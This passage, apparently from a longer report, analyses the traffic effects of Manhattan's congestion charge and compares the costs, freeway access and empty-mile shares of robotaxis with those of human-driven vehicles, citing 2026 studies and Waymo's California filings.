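New York has charged vehicles for entering Manhattan south of 60th Street since January 2025. Two highways along the rivers are exempt. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) lists the rates, which the table converts into minutes for someone who values time at $30 an hour.

| Vehicle | Daytime charge | In minutes |
|---|---|---|
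| Private car | $9 a day | 18 |
| App-hired car | $1.50 a trip | 3 |
| Taxi | $0.75 a trip | 1.5 |

This charge differs by class, but the classes are types of service, and humans drive all the vehicles. A taxi's passengers together pay as much as one private motorist after 12 trips in a day, and an app-hired car's passengers do so after six. The charge on hired cars applies only to trips with a passenger, so a car that cruises the zone empty adds to traffic without being charged for it.

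Cook and colleagues used Google Maps data to measure speeds and compared New York with a weighted mix of other large American cities. They estimate that the charge made traffic in the zone 11% faster. The gain was 15% in the first four months and 10% after that, which is consistent with some drivers coming back once they noticed the quicker streets.

Traffic also sped up outside the zone. On roads where at least four-fifths of drivers were going to, from or through the zone, speeds rose by 6.4%. On motorways and main roads where fewer than a fifth were, they rose by 1% to 1.5%. Many economists had been unsure whether traffic would move to the roads around the zone, but Cook and colleagues found little sign that it did. A model with fixed demand would not have predicted this benefit, which comes from car trips that people stopped making.

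SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) gives more recent figures, based on camera counts by the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the charge. About 500,000 vehicles entered the zone on an average weekday in the first year. From March to mid-September 2026, weekday entries were 3.4% lower than in the same period of 2025. Entries by cars, pickups and vans fell by 7%, while entries by taxis and other hired cars rose by 2% and now make up more than a third of the total.

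The shift towards the class that pays less resembles the Melbourne simulation, where exempt vehicles filled the space that tolled drivers left. The shift is only suggestive, because the rates were the same in both years and the counts include no city without a charge for comparison.

Published speeds for the zone cover different vehicles and hours, which may explain why they seem to conflict. SparkyData notes that the city's measure, based on yellow taxis, fell to 6.5 miles an hour, the lowest in its open records, while the state reported that vehicles were 4% faster in 2025 than before the charge. Both are comparisons over time, whereas the 11% from Cook and colleagues is a comparison with what would have happened without the charge. If the state's 4% and this 11% described the same traffic, speeds would have fallen by about 6% without the charge.

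New York's experience is good evidence that a charge changes how many people drive, but it is poor evidence about how two classes divide between routes. A driver whose destination is in the zone pays the same whichever street they use, so the charge gives them no reason to prefer one route. Only people passing through can avoid the charge by going around the zone. The MTA's cameras record a vehicle's class and where it entered, but not the roads it used before or after.

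### What robotaxis pay

Some costs already differ between autonomous and human-driven vehicles. All the major robotaxi operators in the United States use electric cars and so pay no fuel tax, as Awad Abdelhalim of MIT points out in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter* (2026). Fuel tax rises with distance, which gives drivers of petrol cars a small extra reason to avoid longer routes. This reason applies neither to electric robotaxis nor to people who drive electric cars, so the difference depends on fuel and will shrink as more motorists go electric.

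A bill in the US House of Representatives would introduce an annual registration fee for electric vehicles. Like any annual fee, it would not affect route choice. Robotaxi operators would also pay less per mile because their cars are driven more. Abdelhalim estimates that Waymo's cars in California averaged about 46,700 miles each in 2025, roughly four times as far as an average driver there, so the fee per mile would be about a quarter as large.

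Minneapolis is considering an ordinance that would impose a much larger cost on self-driving car companies. *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the proposal would require a human safety monitor in every self-driving car, paid at least the minimum wage. The hourly cost would be the same on every road, but companies would be more willing to pay a toll for a faster road because they would pay the monitor for less time.

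### Where robotaxis drive, with and without passengers

A company can also keep its vehicles off certain roads, which has the same effect on routes as a prohibitive toll on that class of vehicle alone. Waymo's service in California began in August 2023, but Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, says its freeway service was introduced in the second half of 2025. If passengers travelled only on ordinary streets before then, the restriction kept robotaxis on the slower roads, where the spacing rule gives vehicles with short headways the smallest saving. Limits on the service area have a similar effect and can concentrate a fleet on a few streets. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, describes a ride in which a Waymo with others ahead and behind could not change lanes because the Waymo beside it did not make room.

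Autonomous vehicles seem to choose routes much as human drivers do. Brown and Das (2026), in *Congestion Mitigation in Vehicular Traffic Networks with Multiple Operational Modalities*, write that self-driving systems often pick the route that is best for the individual vehicle. They cite observations of such vehicles but give no figures, so this is only weak evidence that vehicles on sale today are not altruistic in the sense used in routing models.

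Abdelhalim analysed the monthly totals that Waymo must report to California's regulator, and found that its cars had a passenger on board for 54% of their miles. The totals cover 86 million miles and nearly 14 million trips up to December 2025. The share was 36% in the first month and levelled off at 55% to 57% from mid-2025, although the fleet kept growing. By the end of 2025, a car waited about 18 minutes between passengers, and each trip involved about 2.8 miles of empty driving, down from 5.1 at the start. The reports do not record which roads the empty cars used, so they don't show whether a robotaxi takes cheaper or slower routes once its passenger has got out.

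Human drivers for services such as Uber also spend over 40% of their miles without a passenger, according to earlier research that Abdelhalim cites, so robotaxis drive only slightly more of their miles empty than the service they most resemble. A robotaxi that carries passengers for 54% of its miles drives 1.85 miles for every mile with a passenger. To use no more road per passenger trip than a private car, it could take up only a little over half as much room. With the µ of 1.3 from the older Waymo data, it uses about 2.4 times as much road as a private car.
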